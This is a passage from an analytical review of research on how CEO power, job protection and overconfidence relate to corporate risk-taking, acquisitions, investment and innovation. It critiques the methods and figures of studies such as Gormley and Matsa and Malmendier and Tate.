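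If Fahlenbrach is right about the boom, the high average results and the high variability may have the same source. Companies that all make large bets on growth will look very successful in a decade when growth pays off. The losses from those bets only become clear in a bad decade, and most of his sample comes before one.

### Unusual strategies and powerful boards

A CEO's decisions might lead to extreme results through higher spending or through a strategy that competitors have avoided. A company that does what its competitors do will usually get similar results, while one that does something else may do much better or much worse than they do.

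Tang, Crossan and Rowe (2011), in *Dominant CEO, Deviant Strategy, and Extreme Performance*, studied 51 US computer companies from 1997 to 2003. They counted CEOs as dominant if they were very powerful relative to the other top executives, and they included only companies with a single line of business, whose strategies are easier to compare. Companies with dominant CEOs strayed further from the industry's usual strategy and had more extreme results, both big wins and big losses. A powerful board weakened this tendency.

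The study examines a step between CEO power and company performance that Adams and colleagues do not observe. It also looks at an industry where executives have wide discretion, so the effect should be strong there. But 51 companies is a small sample, and the period covers the internet boom and the crash that followed, when an unusual strategy could make or lose a fortune faster than at other times. Causation could run the other way here too, since a board that wants to try something unusual might look for a forceful CEO.

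In *Megalomaniac CEOs* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher, Tang and colleagues say that powerful boards help to control the downside "while leaving the upside potential relatively open", and that a dominant CEO with a powerful board may be an ideal combination.

This result may not hold generally, because in Sah and Stiglitz's model a second approver blocks good projects as well as bad ones. A board can remove the losses and keep most of the gains only if it is much more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one. Some boards may well be, but evidence from one industry is not enough to show that most are.

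### Two crises

The studies above all use US data, and none goes beyond 2003. *CEO power and firm risk* (Aldawsari, Choudhry and Luo, 2024) covers listed companies, including banks, in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Canada and Japan from 2006 to 2021, with 12,836 observations, each of one company in one year. Companies with more powerful CEOs had more volatile shares. Most of the extra volatility was specific to the company rather than market-wide, which is the kind of risk that one CEO's decisions should produce.

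They report that a 1% increase in CEO power is associated with an increase in total risk of about 4–10%. This can't hold over a wide range, because 20% more power would then mean at least 80% more risk. They also calculate market risk by subtracting the standard deviation of company-specific returns from that of total returns, but only variances can be subtracted in this way. If a share's total standard deviation is 5 and its company-specific one is 4, the market's contribution is √(5² − 4²) = 3, whereas their method gives 1. Their method therefore understates market risk, which may exaggerate how much of the effect is company-specific.

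Aldawsari and colleagues expected powerful CEOs to become more careful in a crisis. They found that the link between power and risk hardly changed in the financial crisis that began in 2007 but faded in the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that this is because CEOs had some experience of financial crises but none of pandemics, and powerful CEOs lose confidence when they have nothing to compare events with.

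A simpler explanation is that CEOs had less managerial discretion in 2020. A company's results depended heavily on whether its government had closed its customers' businesses, and no CEO could do much about that. When all CEOs have fewer choices, it matters less who makes the decisions. If the first explanation is right, powerful CEOs take fewer risks in unfamiliar situations, which would be reassuring in any industry that is doing something new. If the second is right, we can learn very little from the pandemic about how they behave in unfamiliar situations that leave them free to act. Share prices alone can't settle this, and it would help to know whether powerful CEOs cut risky spending in 2020 by more than other CEOs did.

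The link between power and risk was also weaker at companies with more women on the board. Aldawsari and colleagues attribute this to closer oversight and to women being more cautious on average, but companies that appoint more women may differ in other ways. The evidence on oversight in general conflicts. Aldawsari and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sheikh in which powerful CEOs took more risk mainly where competition was strong and corporate governance was good, whereas Tang and colleagues found that powerful boards had a moderating effect. Perhaps good governance stops CEOs from playing safe at the shareholders' expense, and so increases risk at some companies and reduces it at others.

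### How much CEOs matter at all

All of this assumes that a CEO's decisions noticeably affect results, which researchers have argued about since 1972. They usually study the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance that coincides with who is CEO, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. In a typical study, by Crossland and Hambrick in 2007, the year accounted for 3.6% of the variation in return on assets, the industry for 11.8%, the company for 19.1% and the CEO for 13.4%. The remaining 52.1% was unexplained. Most estimates of the CEO effect are near 15%.

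Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that most of the measured CEO effect could be chance. Using the usual method, he attributed 17.7% of the variation in companies' return on assets to CEOs. When he replaced every company's return on assets with a random number, which no CEO could have influenced, the method still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3%. He calculated that only 3.9–5.0% of the variation was a CEO effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

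The usual method finds a CEO effect even in random data because CEOs don't serve for long. It credits each CEO with the average result during their time in office, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely zero. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports a replication with 3,627 CEOs and 20,348 company-years, or about 5.6 years per CEO. An average of 5.6 random results has 1/5.6, or 18%, of the variance of a single result. When Quigley and Graffin ran the method on random data, it also explained 18% of the variance, attributing 11 percentage points to CEOs and most of the rest to companies.

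Quigley and Graffin accept the arithmetic but think Fitza drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding thousands of variables will always seem to explain something, and statisticians have a standard correction for this. With that correction, the CEO effect is zero in the random data and 13.0% in the real data. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs really differ after allowing for the spread that a few years of random results would produce. This gave a CEO effect of 0.1% in the random data and 21.8% in the real data.

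That is a convincing answer to the point about random numbers, but real luck doesn't change every year. A CEO may inherit an excellent product or a disaster. Mary Barra, for example, took over at General Motors just as it had to deal with faulty ignition switches from years before. Luck that lasts for most of a CEO's tenure looks the same as ability. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge this and reply that good and bad luck should cancel out over many CEOs.

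They would be right if the CEO effect were an average, but it is a variance. If luck has nothing to do with ability, then:

variance between CEOs = variance due to ability + variance due to lasting luck

Luck may hide a particular CEO's talent, but across a large group it can only make CEOs look more different from each other than they are. Fitza (2017) made a similar argument in his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, which found that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the CEO effect is still mostly chance, even with the newer method. How much of the 21.8% is luck depends on how long luck lasts, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

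Sudden deaths help isolate a CEO's effect on a company, because they are rarely a consequence of the company's results. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that many CEO deaths caused large changes in the share price. Some prices fell, and others rose because shareholders expected to be better off with someone else. The price changes also predicted later changes in operating performance, so shareholders' expectations had some basis. This is good evidence that CEOs affect company results, for better or worse, although it doesn't show what share of all variation in results they explain.

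The averaging argument assumes that other executives also affect a firm's performance. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 CEOs and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017, and found that the other managers had important effects on performance, though smaller than the CEO's.

The lowest estimate of the CEO effect comes from Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari, who studied 3,692 CEOs at 2,103 companies around the world. As Board Agenda (2021) reported, they found that CEOs explain only about 2% of the variability in share returns, compared with 11% for global changes, 4% for the country and 1% for the industry. This is compatible with the 21.8% figure, which is for return on assets rather than share returns. Return on assets is high every year at a company with an excellent CEO, but the share price jumps once, when investors realise how good the CEO is, and returns are ordinary after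 that. A CEO could therefore have a large and lasting effect on profits and almost none on average share returns.

Both figures also leave out most of what Adams and colleagues were looking for. Studies of the CEO effect measure each CEO only by the company's average results during that CEO's time in office. Suppose one company gains 20% and loses 10% in alternate years because its CEO makes every decision alone, while a competitor run by consensus gains 5% every year. Both average 5%, so the two CEOs look identical by this method, and the first company's yearly swings are counted as unexplained variation.

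## Evidence that powerful or protected chief executives take fewer risks

Agency theory predicts that CEOs who are hard to dismiss will take fewer risks, and several studies have found that they do. The best of these studies use US state laws that suddenly made some companies much harder to take over.

### Laws that made managers safer

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. A company whose managers waste money or pass up good opportunities tends to have a low share price, which makes it an attractive target. The threat of a takeover therefore pressures managers even if nobody ever bids.

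Between 1985 and 1997, 33 US states weakened this threat by passing business combination laws. These laws required a buyer who acquired a large stake (typically 10–20%) without the board's prior approval to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed the purchase price and repaid it by selling parts of the company, so the delay made many bids hard to finance.

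These laws help with the problem of endogeneity because most companies had no say in when their state passed one. Often a single company lobbied for the law because it feared a takeover bid. Executives at Greyhound, for example, all but wrote Arizona's. Every other company incorporated in the state then got the same protection.

The laws also apply according to where a company is incorporated, which may be far from where it operates. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, give the example of two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by one incorporated in California. Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories face the New York economy, but only the first has managers who have just become safer. Researchers then calculate:

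effect of the law = change at the protected company − change at the comparison company

Suppose share-price volatility rises from 46% to 48.7% at the protected company and from 46% to 51% at the other. Volatility rises at both, perhaps because of a recession, but the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, 2.7 − 5 = −2.3 percentage points.

Because the states adopted their laws in different years, a company can serve as a comparison before its state's law and as a protected company afterwards. An event in any one year is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the comparison group also includes companies that have been under a law for years. If a law's effect grows over time, those companies are still changing, and the estimate will be too small.

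### The quiet life

In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". The quiet-life hypothesis is that managers will avoid difficult decisions, such as closing an old factory or building a new one, unless someone forces them to act. The main alternative hypothesis was that unsupervised managers build empires, since running a bigger company brings more pay and prestige.

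Bertrand and Mullainathan tested these ideas on US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. In a typical year, about 9% of plants closed or changed owner, and the laws reduced this by about 2 percentage points. The rate at which companies built or bought plants, usually 6.5% a year, also fell by 1 to 2 points, depending on the statistical model. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so companies neither grew nor shrank. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity fell. The only sign of empire-building was in head offices and other support offices, where employment rose by around 10%.

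Most of these changes began only when the laws passed, which suggests that the laws caused them. The exception is plant openings, which were unusually high in the year before a law passed. Companies may have brought some openings forward, which could explain part of the later fall.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected managers made fewer changes, but their study only suggests that these managers took less risk, because it didn't measure how much companies' results varied. Avoiding change can also be risky. Keeping an old factory open, for example, avoids a fight with the union this year but may leave the company with outdated equipment in ten years.

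### Playing it safe

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, used the same laws to study risk directly, in a much wider range of companies from 1976 to 2006. After a law passed, share-price volatility fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5%, compared with companies in the same state and industry. Cash holdings rose by 13% and the number of acquisitions by 27%. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took the company into a new industry.

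The acquisitions suggest that the managers wanted to make their companies safer. The extra purchases in new industries came from companies with high debt and weak cash flow, which were most at risk of bankruptcy, and the buyers often chose companies with large, steady cash flows. Managers who wanted only a quiet life would have bought fewer companies, because acquisitions are a lot of work, and empire-builders would have bought most where they had plenty of spare cash. Investors disliked the deals, and the buyer's share price fell by an average of 1.2% relative to expectations. In the published version, Gormley and Matsa (2016) conclude that protected managers destroy value to reduce their companies' risk.

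Managers with more to lose personally were also more cautious. These purchases increased only where managers owned a larger share of the company than was typical, and the increase was strongest among CEOs under 55, who had more of their careers ahead of them. The ownership result is hard to reconcile with the common view that owning shares makes managers act as shareholders would want.

However, the acquisitions can't explain much of the fall in volatility. The 27% increase amounts to only one extra acquisition per company every 37 years. The value of acquisitions rose by only 0.17% of company assets a year, and debt hardly changed. Either protected managers became more cautious in other ways that Gormley and Matsa didn't identify, or something else made their companies' shares less volatile.

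The two studies also disagree about what protected managers did. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that companies bought fewer plants and diversified no more than before. Gormley and Matsa attribute the difference to flaws in the usual statistical method, including the use of control variables that the laws could have changed. The difference may also come from the data, since a count of plant purchases would miss a manufacturer's purchase of a software company.

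A more basic doubt is how much protection the laws provided. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe one study in which takeover attempts rose 48% less in states that passed such laws, and another that found little effect on the number of takeovers. Companies could also adopt their own defences, and other state laws and court rulings affected how well these worked. Several findings based on business combination laws have changed substantially when researchers accounted for these differences. Gormley and Matsa report that their results hold when they control for other takeover laws and rulings and exclude companies that lobbied for protection. These checks make their study more convincing than most in this group, though the checks can't fully measure how protected each company already was.

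Protection also seems to matter less in competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the laws reduced operating performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. Giroud and Mueller didn't study volatility, but a manager who is about to lose customers to competitors probably can't have a quiet life, even if the company is safe from a takeover.

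### Powerful CEOs at banks

The takeover laws changed how easily outsiders could remove a CEO, but not how much power the CEO had over directors and colleagues. *Strong Boards, CEO Power and Bank Risk-Taking* (Pathan, 2009) examined 212 large US bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004. Banks took less risk when the CEO had more control over the board's decisions, and more risk when the board was small and represented shareholders' interests more strongly.

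A board that faithfully represents a bank's shareholders may want more risk than the CEO does, even though people often expect a strong board to limit risk. Bank shareholders have an unusual incentive to take risks because, when a bank makes risky loans with borrowed money, they keep the profits if the loans succeed, while depositors, other lenders or the government bear part of the loss if the loans fail.

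The findings on banks conflict, though. *CEO power and corporate strategies* (Brahma and Economou, 2023) lists Pathan's study among the few that link CEO power to less risk. It also cites two 2023 studies, by Pour and colleagues and by Shabir and colleagues, that found more risk at banks with powerful CEOs. In addition, Pathan's data end before the financial crisis, which first exposed some of the risks banks had taken earlier.

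### Narrower reactions to acquisitions

Gong and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that power makes results more extreme. They proposed that powerful CEOs reject acquisitions that could go very well or very badly, and tested this on 3,180 acquisitions announced by listed, non-financial US companies between 1996 and 2023. Each deal was worth at least $10 million and at least 2% of the buyer's market value.

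They gave each CEO a power score from 0 to 5, with one point each for chairing the board, having served about ten years or more, having a large board, having relatively few independent directors, and having strong takeover defences. They then measured the buyer's company-specific return over the five days around the announcement. If powerful CEOs avoid uncertain deals, investors' reactions to their announcements should be smaller, whether positive or negative.

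The reactions were indeed smaller. When the power score was one standard deviation (about one point) higher, the average gain was 5.69% smaller and the average loss 5.05% smaller. The average gain was about 5% of the share price, so a gain 5.69% smaller is about 4.7%. For a buyer worth $10 billion, that is a difference of roughly $28 million. The effect is statistically clear and holds when Gong and colleagues change the minimum deal size or calculate the score differently, but it is modest.

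Some of their other conclusions are less secure. They report that power reduces gains more than losses, but the estimates are 0.27 and 0.25 percentage points per point of power, and each has a margin of error several times larger than the difference between them. With their alternative score, power reduces losses more than gains. They also report a stronger effect in the financial crisis, when one point of power reduced reactions by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.20 in a sample that excludes the crisis and the pandemic. This fits the theory, since a CEO who fears failure should be most careful when failure is most likely, but only 389 deals date from the crisis, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

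Gong and colleagues also tried to show that CEO power causes the smaller reactions. They used the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms (a 2002 US law and stock exchange rules from the same period), which required more independent directors and stricter oversight. If power had been keeping reactions small, weakening it should have made them larger. They compared the three years before 2002 with the three years after, and found that reactions to powerful CEOs' deals grew by about 1.6 percentage points relative to reactions to weak CEOs' deals.

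That is what they predicted, but the estimate is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The yearly figures are also erratic, and the figure for 2000, before the reforms, is slightly higher than that for 2005. The companies in each group changed too. A company that appointed more independent directors after the reforms lost a point and might have dropped out of the high-power group, so the comparison doesn't follow the same CEOs as their power declined.

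The long-term trend is no more conclusive. Extreme reactions became more common between the 1990s and the 2020s, while the average power score fell from 2.3 to 1.5. Gong and colleagues measure the first trend with kurtosis, which is higher when results include more extreme values than a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Kurtosis rose from 3.8 before 2002 to 5.4 after 2016. If the decline in CEO power explained this rise, kurtosis should also be higher among weaker CEOs. In the raw data it is lower, at 4.3 for CEOs who score 1 and 6.1 for the small group who score 5. The standard deviation of reactions shows no clear pattern across the scores either. The narrowing at higher scores appears only after adjusting for the year, the industry and other features of the company and the deal. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make the result depend more on the choice of statistical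 model.

Caution doesn't seem to have hurt the companies with powerful CEOs, which had higher profits and share returns on average in the years after an acquisition. But the protected managers in Gormley and Matsa's study made acquisitions that investors disliked, so their caution was costly. Perhaps the results differ because turning down a doubtful acquisition is often wise, while buying an unrelated business to make bankruptcy less likely usually isn't.

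### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between studies comes from researchers counting different things as power. In the 1990s, companies had more variable results when their CEO was a founder or the only insider on the board, but Gong and colleagues' score includes neither characteristic. Most of the characteristics it does include could reduce risk even if the CEO doesn't dominate anyone.

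| Part of the score | Why it might indicate power | Why it might affect risk in another way |
|---|---|---|
| CEO chairs the board | The CEO controls the agenda | No obvious reason |
| Large board | Directors find it harder to organise against the CEO | More opinions moderate each decision |
| Few independent directors | Directors may owe their jobs to the CEO | More executives may share in decisions |
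| Long service | The CEO has had time to gain influence | The CEO may have become set in their ways |
| Takeover defences | Outsiders can't easily remove the CEO | A safe CEO is free to avoid risk |

Board size is the clearest problem. According to the averaging argument, a decision shared among 12 people should be less extreme than one shared among six. If large boards make more moderate acquisitions for this reason, the score will make powerful CEOs look cautious when the real cause is that they share decisions with more people. Pathan's finding that banks with small boards took more risk supports this concern. Gong and colleagues could test for this by leaving board size out of the score, but their alternative score uses the same five parts, including board size.

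They suggest instead that power makes everyday decisions more variable but makes CEOs careful with highly visible ones. An acquisition attracts immediate public judgement, while a bad research budget may go unnoticed for years. Fahlenbrach's data offer some support for this. Founders spent more on research and equipment than their successors but made smaller acquisitions than other CEOs, mostly in industries they knew.

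Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Gormley and Matsa found that companies' shares became less volatile overall, in addition to their acquisitions becoming less risky. The protected managers in their study also went ahead with more acquisitions despite poor market reactions, so they apparently feared bankruptcy more than public criticism. *The double-edged sword of political power in Chinese merger and acquisitions* reports that, across 1,346 deals by Chinese listed companies from 2008 to 2024, politically powerful CEOs were more likely to complete deals after the market had reacted badly, partly because completing them reduced the CEO's risk of losing the job. So visible failure doesn't restrain powerful CEOs everywhere, though data on which deals they complete don't show how risky those deals were.

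A better explanation is that protection from removal and dominance over colleagues have different effects. Protection lets CEOs follow their own preferences, and many prefer less risk than shareholders do. Dominance means that fewer people correct the CEO's mistakes. The takeover laws changed only protection, and volatility fell. Results were more variable when the CEO was the only insider on the board, which is closer to dominance. The type of dominance should also matter, and Gong and colleagues' model gives the CEO only a veto, which is the cautious type.

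This explanation fits the findings best, but none of these studies tested it properly. A proper test would measure both protection and dominance at the same companies and check whether they have opposite effects. The bank studies are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because researchers have linked CEO power at banks to both more and less risk.

Whether a CEO is a founder or a hired manager explains part of the remaining difference. A hired CEO may mainly want to keep the job and a good reputation, while a founder may care more about making the company as important as possible. Ownership alone can't explain why they differ, because the managers in Gormley and Matsa's study who owned more of their companies took fewer risks. Founder status doesn't explain everything either, because other CEOs who were the only insider on the board also had somewhat more variable results.

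Founders with large voting stakes are usually both dominant and protected, so the two lines of evidence imply opposite predictions about how much risk they take. Founder-led companies had the most variable results of any group that Adams and colleagues studied. Any caution that came from the founders' job security was apparently not enough to offset their dominance, their ambitions or the kind of companies they ran.

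## Overconfident chief executives: measurement, investment and innovation

The averaging argument assumes that executives' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Overconfident CEOs overestimate the returns from their own decisions or underestimate the risks, so their mistakes are mostly in one direction. Suppose a CEO tends to overvalue acquisition targets by $20 million and four colleagues have no such bias. If all five opinions count equally, the company's bids will be $4 million too high on average. If the CEO's opinion has 60% of the weight, they will be $12 million too high, and if the CEO decides alone, $20 million. The harm from a CEO's power therefore depends partly on the CEO's biases, which do more damage as that power grows.

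The most widely used measure of CEO overconfidence relies on what CEOs do with their own money rather than on surveys. Few CEOs would admit to being overconfident, and their answers would mostly show how they like to present themselves.

### Inferring beliefs from share options

Companies often pay CEOs partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A typical option lasts ten years, and the CEO can exercise it (buy the share) at any time after about the fourth year.

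Suppose a CEO receives 100,000 options with an exercise price of $50, and nine years later the shares trade at $100. The CEO could buy 100,000 shares for $5 million, sell them immediately for $10 million, and keep $5 million before tax. The options are 100% "in the money" because the market price is 100% above the exercise price. If the CEO instead waited another year and the share price fell by 40%, to $60, the gain would shrink by 80%, to $1 million. If the price fell below $50, the options would be worthless.

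An ordinary investor usually has no reason to exercise an option early, because the right to wait has value and the investor can spread the risk over other holdings. But CEOs can't sell their stock options or bet against their own company's shares, and their pay, reputation and next job all depend on that company. A cautious CEO should therefore exercise once the gain is large enough and invest the money elsewhere.

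Some CEOs wait longer to exercise their options. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) argued that these CEOs probably expect the share price to keep rising under their leadership. Their best-known measure, Longholder, counts a CEO as overconfident for every year in the data if the CEO ever holds an option until its final year. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) also required the option to be at least 40% in the money when that year begins, which in the example means a share price of at least $70.

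The 40% figure comes from a model of when CEOs should exercise their options if they have two-thirds of their wealth in the company and a fairly ordinary dislike of risk. The exact threshold hardly matters, because most of these CEOs held options that were far above it. The median option they held into its final year was 253% in the money. In the example, that would mean a share price of $176.50 and an unrealized gain of $12.65 million.

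Malmendier and Tate used two other measures in 2005, and the three produce very different numbers of overconfident CEOs.

| Measure | A CEO counts as overconfident after | CEOs who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Longholder | Holding an option until its final year | 85 of 661 (13%) |
| Holder 67 | Failing at least twice to exercise options that were 67% in the money in their fifth year | 58 of 113 (51%) |
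| Net Buyer | Being a net buyer of the company's shares in most of the first five years in the data | 97 of 158 (61%) |

The percentages differ partly because Holder 67 and Net Buyer apply only to CEOs with enough data or suitable options. But the measures are also only weakly correlated across CEOs. The correlation was 0.25 between Longholder and Holder 67, 0.06 between Net Buyer and Holder 67, and 0.01 between Net Buyer and Longholder. Malmendier and Tate think all three capture the same effect, which is hard to believe of Net Buyer.

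The option measures also have a serious gap for a study of risk-taking. People usually take overconfidence to include both expecting high returns and underestimating risk, but the measures identify only CEOs who expect high returns. Much of an option's value comes from the chance of a large rise in the share price, so a CEO who wrongly thinks the price will barely move has less reason to keep holding options.

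### Other reasons to hold an option

A CEO might hold options because of good news that investors haven't heard yet. Malmendier and Tate reply that such news is temporary, while CEOs seem to hold options out of habit. CEOs with options 67% in the money in the fifth year exercised them late 32% of the time if they had never exercised such options late before, and 64% of the time if they had done so once.

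CEOs with inside information should also profit from waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared late exercisers' returns with what they would have earned by exercising in the fifth year and buying the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Late exercisers beat the index only 46% of the time, so Malmendier and Tate concluded that inside information doesn't explain the delay. However, the average return from waiting was 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year above the index, depending on the assumed sale price. Individual results varied so much that this may be luck, but it hardly suggests that waiting was a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is stronger for the Longholder measure. CEOs who still held options that were at least 40% in the money in the ninth year would have done better on average with the index, although this difference could also be due to chance.

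Malmendier and Tate also checked their measure against press coverage. They searched five newspapers and magazines for articles that called a CEO "confident" or "optimistic", or used words such as "cautious", "conservative", "frugal" or "steady", and read the articles to check that the words described the CEO. CEOs who held their options too long were more likely than others to be portrayed in the press as confident or optimistic, and Malmendier and Tate got similar results on acquisitions when they used the press measure instead.

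The check is useful because journalists don't usually know when a CEO's options expire. It supports the view that CEOs who exercise their options late are confident, but it can't show that they are *over*confident, because a CEO with excellent prospects would also sound optimistic. It also relies on few articles. The average CEO appeared in about nine a year, and each type of description appeared in fewer than one article per CEO every ten years.

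### Why overconfident CEOs invest when they have cash

Companies tend to invest more in years when they have more cash, even when their investment opportunities look equally good. One traditional explanation is that managers waste spare cash on making their companies bigger. Another is that managers know more than investors do, and won't issue new shares when investors undervalue the company.

Malmendier and Tate offer a third explanation, in which managers are honest and investors value the company correctly. An overconfident CEO makes two related mistakes. The CEO overestimates what new projects will earn, and therefore also thinks that the company's shares are worth more than their market price. Selling new shares then looks like giving away part of the company too cheaply. In a simplified version of their model, the CEO goes ahead with a project if:

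true return × (1 + Δ) > what the money seems to cost

Δ is the proportion by which the CEO overestimates returns. A dollar of the company's own cash costs a dollar. But if the CEO thinks that the shares are worth 10% more than their price, raising a dollar by selling shares seems to cost $1.10. With Δ at 20%, the CEO makes these choices:

| True return on $1 | Return the CEO expects | Decision with spare cash | Decision if it must sell shares |
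|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | $0.96 | Reject | Reject |
| $0.90 | $1.08 | Accept | Reject |
| $0.95 | $1.14 | Accept | Accept |
| $1.05 | $1.26 | Accept | Accept |

A CEO without this bias would accept only the last project, however the company paid for it. The overconfident CEO also accepts two money-losing projects when the company has spare cash but only one of them when it doesn't, so a shortage of cash improves this CEO's decisions.

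Overconfidence can also lead a CEO to invest too little. Suppose a company has to sell shares to raise $1 for a project that would return $1.05. The CEO overestimates the return by 10%, and so expects $1.155, but also thinks the shares are worth 20% more than their price, so raising the $1 seems to cost $1.20. The CEO therefore turns down a good investment. Whether overconfidence leads to too much investment or too little, it makes investment depend more on how much cash the company has. This effect should be strongest at companies that can't borrow much more and would have to sell shares.

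Boards usually pay CEOs in shares and options to make them act in shareholders' interests. The model also implies that more shares won't change an overconfident CEO's decisions, because such a CEO already believes that every project will benefit shareholders.

### Investment and cash flow

Malmendier and Tate tested this on large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Their equation was, in outline:

investment = a + b₁ × cash flow + b₂ × overconfident + b₃ × (cash flow × overconfident) + effects of other characteristics

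The coefficient b₃ is how much more of each dollar of cash flow an overconfident CEO invests. It was 0.23 using the Holder 67 measure of overconfidence. If two similar companies each had an extra $100 million of cash flow, the one with the overconfident CEO would invest $23 million more of it. This figure fell to $17 million when Malmendier and Tate allowed the effect of cash flow on investment to vary by industry.

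They then ranked companies by how much each would need to sell shares to expand. In the most dependent fifth, the difference between overconfident and other CEOs was $50 million per $100 million of cash flow. There was no clear difference in the other four-fifths. This pattern is the best evidence for their explanation, because it would not obviously arise if confident CEOs just tended to run fast-growing companies.

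To test again whether inside information explained the result, they separated late exercisers who had lost money on at least one of their options from those who had always profited. The effect was just as large among those who had lost money, at 0.24. This counts against the idea that the CEOs were acting on inside information, though well-informed people can also be unlucky, and only ten CEOs were in the group that had always profited.

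Economists disagree about what a link between cash flow and investment means. High cash flow may indicate that a company's products are selling well and that it has good reasons to expand, and Tobin's Q, the standard control for investment opportunities, captures this imperfectly. If CEOs at companies with strong prospects also hold on to their stock options, the data would look much the same without any overconfidence. Comparing different CEOs at the same company would help, but few companies in the data had both CEOs classed as overconfident and CEOs who were not. The estimates from this comparison pointed in the same direction as the main results, but they were less certain when Malmendier and Tate allowed for correlation between a company's results in different years.

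In a side result that concerns power more directly, Malmendier and Tate found that CEOs who were also president and chair invested more of their companies' cash flow than other CEOs did. So did CEOs born in the 1930s, perhaps because growing up in the Great Depression had taught them to distrust financial markets. When Malmendier and Tate put all these characteristics into one equation, overconfidence, birth in the 1930s and a financial education still had strong effects. They don't list holding all three titles among the effects that survived.

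### Acquisitions

Overconfidence should also lead CEOs to buy too many companies, because they overestimate what they can do with someone else's business. Malmendier and Tate tested this on 394 of the same companies, counting only acquisitions worth at least 5% of the buyer's value. Longholder CEOs made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for other CEOs. Malmendier and Tate report the difference in odds, which were 65% higher for overconfident CEOs.

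The difference remained in comparisons of CEOs at the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option until its final year and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held options into their final year and made four acquisitions in 11 years.

The theory most clearly predicts that overconfident CEOs will make more acquisitions at companies with plenty of cash, where they don't have to sell shares they think are underpriced. Overconfident CEOs had 97% higher odds of making an acquisition than other CEOs at cash-rich companies, and 55% higher odds at the rest. This difference is in the predicted direction but is small enough to be due to chance.

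Over the three days around an acquisition announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% relative to expectations if the CEO was overconfident and 0.12% otherwise. For a company worth $10 billion, those losses are $90 million and $12 million. The difference persisted after controls for the CEO's shareholding, the size of the board, how the company paid, and whether the target was in a related business.

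Overconfident CEOs were especially likely to buy companies in other industries. Gormley and Matsa's protected managers also made such acquisitions, but apparently to make their own companies safer. Longholder CEOs left millions of dollars of their own money at risk in the company. A frightened manager wouldn't do that, and neither would an empire-builder who knew that the acquisitions were bad for shareholders. Buying companies in other industries can therefore result from too much caution or too much confidence, and researchers can't tell which from the number of acquisitions alone.

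A weakness of the Longholder measure is that it classifies a CEO's earlier years using later behavior. A CEO who holds an option until its final year for the first time in 1990 also counts as overconfident in 1982. When Malmendier and Tate counted CEOs as overconfident only after they had first done this, these CEOs' odds of making an acquisition were still 48% higher, but the result was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

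### More innovation

Boards may have reason to hire overconfident CEOs, even though overconfidence can make them waste money. Most research projects fail, and a CEO who saw the odds clearly might not start enough of them. Overconfidence could also offset the caution that agency theory predicts.

Galasso and Simcoe (2011) applied the option measure to large US companies over the same period, 1980 to 1994. Companies with overconfident CEOs produced more patents, even after weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it, a rough guide to its importance. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) studied the years from 1993 to 2003 with both the option measure and a press measure. Companies with overconfident CEOs spent more on research and obtained more patents and citations, both in total and per dollar of research spending. Their shares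 were also more volatile.

The volatility finding links overconfidence to the wider spread of results at companies with powerful CEOs. But the innovation gains appeared only in innovative industries, which suggests that overconfidence helps only where there are good risky projects to choose.

Inside information is harder to dismiss as an explanation here than it was for acquisitions. A CEO who knows that the company's laboratory has a promising project has a sensible reason to keep stock options for several years, and the patents will follow whether or not the CEO is overconfident. Patents are also an incomplete measure of success. They leave out failed projects, which show up only as spending, and a company can own many well-cited patents without making money from them.

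Boards seem to choose overconfident people. In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) studied 3,188 internal promotions to CEO at US companies from 1994 to 2011. Using similar option measures, they found that more overconfident senior executives were more likely to get the job. Companies that promoted an overconfident executive then grew faster and obtained more patents than companies that promoted someone else.

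On average, these appointments did not change the company's value. Value rose at large, low-risk companies, which may have needed major changes. But boards whose members were hard to remove or had many other commitments also tended to promote overconfident executives, and those appointments had no clear effect on value. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a distracted board may mistake a risk-taker's luck for talent.

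This complicates all the results so far, because some of the apparent effects of overconfident CEOs may instead come from the kinds of companies that choose to hire them.

### Comparing the measure with personality assessments

Many results depend on whether holding an option indicates overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compares the option measure with detailed assessments of CEOs' personalities. A consulting firm, ghSMART, had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs, each for about four hours, and graded them on 30 characteristics. Of these, 67 later became CEOs of public companies, including nine Longholders.

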